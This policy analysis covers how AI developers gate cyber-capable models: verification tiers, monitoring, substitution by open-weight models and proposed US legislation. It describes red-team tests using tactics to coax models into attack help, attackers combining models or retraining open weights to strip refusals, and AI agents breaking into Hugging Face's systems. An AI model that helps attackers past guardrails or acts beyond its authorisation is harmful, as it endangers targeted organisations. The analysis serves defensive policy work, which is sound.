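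Some defenders don't need to prompt the model themselves. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious person can steer a model directly, so a product that returns only patches or alerts is much safer. Anthropic is working with security companies to build Mythos 5 into their products in the same way. OpenAI's partners offer more than 35 products and services that use its cyber models.

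Buying a security product that scans code for flaws may be the most practical route for a small organisation, which can do so without employing anyone who would qualify for verification. Some risk remains, because a list of flaws is also useful to an attacker who has the same code. The scans are meant for code that the customer owns, but anyone can get a copy of open-source code. Anthropic notes that people can sometimes build an exploit from a public vulnerability report or a patch. The attacker would still have to write the exploit, but this is easier now that other models can help.

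A product that only returns patches also doesn't help defenders whose work is less predictable. An incident responder, for example, has to ask new questions as the evidence comes in, and the product can't answer them.

### Choosing a response for each kind of request

Verification is one of several ways to handle a request. Irregular's 2024 guide to dual-use policy lists five: allow the request, allow it and monitor, allow it after some verification, refuse it and monitor, or refuse it.

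Allowing requests and monitoring them for misuse keeps a model open to students, volunteers and people in countries where verification is difficult. However, the developer may discover misuse only after the damage is done. This approach therefore suits work such as scanning public systems, where a single answer does little harm but a pattern of requests could reveal misuse.

Verifying users makes sense when a single answer could do serious harm and few people need that answer. Irregular recommends some form of verification above a certain level of technical complexity. Basic techniques are useful to many people and easy to find elsewhere, while expert techniques interest a smaller group, most of whom work for known organisations and can prove it. Independent researchers, some of whom are very good, are an exception.

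Monitoring can also be useful after a refusal. Someone who rewrites the same request thirty times is more likely to be a threat than someone who makes one odd request and moves on. The developer can use the account's request history to restrict the account or to notice that it has been refusing a legitimate user. Refusal with no follow-up makes the most sense when the request is for something like ransomware.

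Irregular also suggests taking timing into account. A developer might block its model from writing an exploit for a flaw that has just become public, then allow it once most organisations have installed the fix. This would deny attackers help when the exploit is most valuable. But defenders also need to test their systems most urgently in those first few days, so the rule would work much better if it exempted verified users.

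Irregular also suggests provisional access, which could help people who lack formal credentials. A developer grants access, reviews how the person uses it, and then extends or withdraws it. A volunteer could build up a record of honest work in place of a certificate. A patient attacker could do the same, but would have to behave well for months on each account and start over after a ban.

### Is there evidence that tiered access reduces misuse?

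There is no public evidence that tiered access reduces misuse. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how many approved accounts it later caught misusing its models, how many dishonest applications it rejected, or how misuse rates differ between tiers. OpenAI said in September that thousands of defenders in about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces used Daybreak, which shows demand for access but not whether the tiers reduce misuse.

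Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, but this doesn't test tiered access either. Fable was open to the public behind strict guardrails, while Mythos was available only to a small group of carefully chosen organisations, so one would expect very little misuse of Mythos even if the vetting added nothing. The finding also covers a period that ended in August. In October, Anthropic opened Mythos models to individuals and a much wider range of organisations, which will be a harder test of tiered access.

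There is better evidence that access helps defenders. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic and about 50 Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software in the project's first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview's help, more than ten times as many as it had caught with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But serious flaws found through the project took about two weeks to patch on average, and some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. Giving more people access to the model may therefore improve security less than might be expected from the number of flaws found, unless they also get help with repairs.

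Developers could test their verification much as they test their other guardrails, by hiring people to apply with fake companies and borrowed credentials. They could then publish how many got through, along with the share of detected malicious activity that comes from approved accounts. In the invented example, tiered access was worthwhile when that share was 2% but had lost its advantage by 4%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure.

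## What can deployment policy do when other models are less guarded?

Deployment policy can still keep attackers from getting help that only the strongest models can give. It can do little about tasks that a free model handles just as well, because an attacker who is refused can switch to that model. Most of the AI-assisted attacks that British authorities have described seem to involve such tasks.

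### When a refusal prevents harm

Substitution is when an attacker who has been refused turns to something else, such as an open-weight model, another company's less guarded model, an older model or their own skill. A refusal prevents harm only if the attacker has no adequate substitute.

Suppose an attack would succeed with probability p if the guarded model helped, and with probability q if the attacker used the best substitute. If the guarded model refuses and the attacker then switches to the substitute, the chance of success falls by p − q. In an invented example where p is 60%, the refusal lowers the chance by 10 percentage points if q is 50%, and by 55 points if q is 5%. Some attackers may instead give up after a refusal. If a share g of them do, the average reduction is p − (1 − g)q, so with q at 50%, the reduction would double to 20 points if 20% of attackers gave up. Guardrails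 can therefore help a little even when a decent substitute exists, although one of the attackers in Cisco Talos's records switched to an unguarded model and finished the job.

The value of q varies widely between tasks. Almost any model can write a routine scanning script, but even GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the Zero Energy test network. An attacker can also combine models, as Trajectory Labs' testers did against Fable 5.1. The attacker could use a free model for the easy steps and need the guarded one only for the step that the free model can't do. Developers should therefore judge whether attackers have a substitute by looking at the hardest step of an attack.

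### How often open and closed models give harmful answers

*How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a comparison of six models that Scale AI ran in September. Scale tests models for AI developers, businesses and governments. Its staff gave each model 1,849 human-written prompts, covering eight kinds of attacker capability and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another language model classified an answer as a violation if it was oriented toward attack and specific enough to act on.

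The leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts (about 814). Every closed frontier model stayed under 16% (fewer than 296 prompts), and the best two stayed under 1% (fewer than 19).

The gap between open and closed models is large, but differences among closed models also matter. An attacker can choose the most permissive model that is good enough for the job. If one developer cuts its model's rate of compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 0.1% while another's stays near 16%, the change will hardly affect most attackers.

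The test measured how willing the models were to answer, which is only part of what an attacker needs. Each prompt got a single reply, so the results are weak evidence of whether a model could carry out an attack over many steps. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing models as coding agents and having experts judge what they build. A model that refused everything would also have scored a perfect 0%. However, a determined attacker could probably get more help from the open-weight model than the 44% figure suggests, because they could retry as often as they liked or retrain it to refuse less.

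Scale also scores "capability uplift" by asking what the user would still have to supply after the model's answer. Someone who gets an explanation still has to write the code, while someone who gets working code only has to choose a target. This is a useful measure of the model's contribution, but it doesn't account for what the user could have got elsewhere. Two models could provide the same working code and both score badly, even though an attacker refused by one could have got the code from the other.

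Oathout and colleagues conclude that a frontier model "protects no one" by refusing to explain a port scanner, a common tool that finds open entry points on a network. That is surely right, but the 44% figure can't show that refusing to help with the hardest tasks also protects no one, since an open-weight model may be willing to help with those and fail.

### What attackers are using now

On 24 November, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described a rise in attacks by people using AI agents. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen this since September and that it affected organisations in several sectors. The attackers used public agent frameworks designed for security testing, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". One such framework was reportedly used in an attack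 on the European Commission.

A developer's guardrails don't apply to someone who downloads an open model. But someone who buys resold access to a closed model still sends requests through the developer's systems, where classifiers can block them and staff can close the account. Better enforcement can therefore reach these buyers, though the person using an account may not know whoever opened it.

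The NCSC found that none of the exploited weaknesses were new, and that the agents' tools gave typical attackers nothing they couldn't already get. AI mostly made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency thinks good security practice would prevent nearly all of what it had seen.

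Three weeks earlier, the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned that Britain might soon face an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. Martin (2026) adds in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more flaws, even though software companies were discovering far more of them. This is consistent with the later post if attackers were mainly using old flaws more often.

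Signs of this have also appeared outside Britain. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports a claim by the Israeli company Dream that agents running on open-source frameworks carried out an attack on Taiwan's government, from reconnaissance to data theft. Taiwan suspects groups linked to China.

### Do guardrails buy enough time to justify their cost?

The argument for strict guardrails is that they deny attackers the largest gains and give defenders time to prepare. GPT-6 Astra came out about ten weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol and could solve Zero Energy. An attacker whose best alternative was a model as good as Sol would have gained a great deal from an unguarded Astra.

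AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months gives a rough idea of how much a delay matters. If open-weight models follow the same path as the best closed models but 9.4 months later, they can complete tasks only a quarter as long at any given time. Defenders seem to be using the delay. Horne said that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in one month.

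Critics reply that guardrails mainly burden defenders, who make up most of the people asking for help. Moussouris and Cisco Talos have made similar arguments, and Oathout and colleagues add that attackers will find a more permissive model, while a developer who is refused loses the help. The NCSC's account fits this view, since guardrails on the strongest models did not stop attacks that used open models.

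The critics have the better case on routine work but not on the hardest tasks. Their evidence is also easier to collect, because blocked defenders complain and routine attacks leave victims, while nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen because an attacker couldn't use Astra. The lack of detected cyber misuse on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models is consistent with guardrails working, but doesn't prove it.

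Developers could decide much of what to block task by task. They could regularly test the best open-weight models on the kinds of work that developers' guardrails block, and stop blocking a task once an open model does it about as well as their own. Anthropic's rule on searching for software flaws already works roughly this way.

This test is risky if developers also apply it to each other's closed models. If every company allows whatever a competitor allows, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. The better response is to press that company to tighten its guardrails, which is possible with a closed model but not with an open one that thousands of people have already downloaded.

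### What each deployment choice can do

Besides refusing requests, developers can control when they release a model, who gets it first and what happens after something goes wrong.

| Choice | What it can do | What it can't do | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed or staged release | Allow time for testing and repairs | Stop attackers from using other models meanwhile | Too late |
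| Early access for defenders | Let them find and fix flaws first | Protect organisations that don't install the fixes | The head start is over |
| Withholding some capabilities | Deny help with the most dangerous tasks | Spare honest users who need the same help | Unreliable, because users can retrain the model |
| Monitoring and bans | Cut off attackers and reveal their methods | Undo break-ins that came before the ban | Only where a hosting company does it |
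| Sharing threat information | Warn victims and other developers | Expose attackers nobody has noticed | Still works, but with fewer usage records |
| Withdrawing a model | End its use within hours | Take back what attackers have already obtained | Impossible for existing copies |

The first two choices work well together if the delay is long enough. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Those 12 days allowed some extra testing but, going by Project Glasswing's experience, were barely enough to patch a serious flaw. Glasswing's launch partners had Mythos Preview for about two months before the public got Fable 5. That head start is more useful, but it still does little for an organisation that hasn't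 installed last year's updates.

Sharing threat information loses less of its value than the other choices when attackers switch to another model. If a company learns how attackers are getting into networks like its own, it can close the gap whatever model they use. Developers can also warn each other. The person who attacked the Mexican government had accounts with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the first company to notice could have alerted the other. A bipartisan bill introduced in July would let AI companies and security researchers share more information about AI security threats and coordinate their responses (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026).

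Withdrawing a model is the bluntest choice because it cuts off defenders along with attackers, as the June export controls on Fable 5 showed. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) announced a bill that would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. Throttling could be the most useful of the three, since a developer could slow or narrow a model's use while investigating. The developer would need to prepare for this and decide beforehand who has the authority to act at night or on a weekend.

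### Why open weights rule out several of these

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. A closed model's weights stay on servers that the developer or its partners control, and each request passes through whatever checks the developer has put there. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't classify their requests, review their history or close their account.

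An open-weight model keeps the refusals its developer trained into it, which may partly explain why Scale's leading open-weight model produced violations on 44% of prompts rather than nearly all of them. But users control the weights that store those refusals, and can weaken or remove them with further training. If the developer later publishes a safer version, attackers can keep using the old one.

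When people rent an open model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves, the company can monitor requests and ban customers, much as the developer of a closed model can. An attacker can respond by switching to another host, or by buying or renting hardware to run the model. For large models, that hardware may cost enough to put off casual users.

A developer of open models therefore has to do most of its safety work before release. It can test the model with its refusals removed, give defenders early access, or publish the weights only after better-defended software is in wide use. It also has to allow for what other people will add later, because a new framework could make the same weights much more dangerous. A developer of closed models can tighten its classifiers when this happens.

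Open weights also benefit defenders. When guardrails on commercial models interfered with their investigation, Hugging Face's staff relied on an open model, which they could use without waiting for anyone's approval. Delaying every open release would take away some of that benefit, and delaying a model that adds little to what is already available would protect almost nobody. It makes more sense to compare each new open model with existing ones before deciding whether to delay it.

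For open models that have already been released, the remaining options are defensive. After Zero Energy fell, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). This advice works equally well whether the attacker uses an open model, a stolen account or no AI.

### What governments already do

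Governments test models, press developers about releases, defend their own networks and increasingly use the models themselves. In the United States, an executive order issued on 2 June set up voluntary cyber reviews for advanced models. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the order also directed the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to help other agencies get defensive tools, possibly including frontier models, and created a clearinghouse for voluntary cooperation with industry.

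The order says its section on these reviews does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has created a licensing regime anyway, through steps such as the controls on Anthropic and the approval of GPT-5.6. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, but the sequence of events supports much of its argument, because a request to wait isn't very voluntary when the government has just forced a competitor's model offline.

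In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published its framework for reviewing models. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell which models it covered, who had access to it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would affect defenders abroad, since the UK's AISI has found some of the most important weaknesses in American models' guardrails.

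Governments also want models that will carry out attacks. Just Security cites reporting from June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency use Mythos for offensive operations. A presidential memorandum in the summer ordered a programme to let approved companies carry out cyber operations against foreign criminal groups under federal oversight, and it does not exclude AI agents. Just Security recommends testing such agents in realistic simulated networks before they are used, monitoring them in real time and keeping records that nobody can alter. These safeguards would also make it easier to notice if someone stole access to a model that will attack on request.

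### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress on 4 December. None of them is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals cover frontier models in general, so one with strong cyber abilities would come under the same rules as the others.

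| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) |
| Status | Revised version of a July bill | Announced 3 December | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside AI companies |
| Main requirement | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external use |

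The original FRONTIER Act had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, who hasn't formally joined the revised version. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House received the original on 23 July and referred it to two committees. Targeted News Service carried Schiff's announcement of the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that currently has support from both parties.

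The July version of FRONTIER would have required developers to report "critical safety incidents". These included theft of a model's weights, loss of control, certain kinds of deception by the model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that had materialised (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A campaign like GTG-1002 might not have qualified. For cyber misuse, a duty to report smaller attacks would be more useful, because it would start to show how much misuse developers detect and how late.

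MONITOR would put the decision before release, which is the right time for an open-weight model because it can't be made later. Approval at launch covers less for a closed model, since the developer will keep changing the guardrails afterwards.

SAFE would go furthest, by letting CAISI limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The liability rule seems to suit cases like the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It is less clear that the rule would cover a customer who deliberately uses an agent for crime, which is the problem cyber guardrails mainly address. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also proposes safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties.

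None of these bills could stop a company in another country from publishing weights. Congress could restrict what American firms host or sell, but an attacker abroad could still download a Chinese model such as Kimi. American law can therefore have its greatest effect on a model only while that model is more capable than anything freely available.

That makes SAFE's timetable a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months held, models could by then complete cyber tasks about 14 times as long as when the bill passed.
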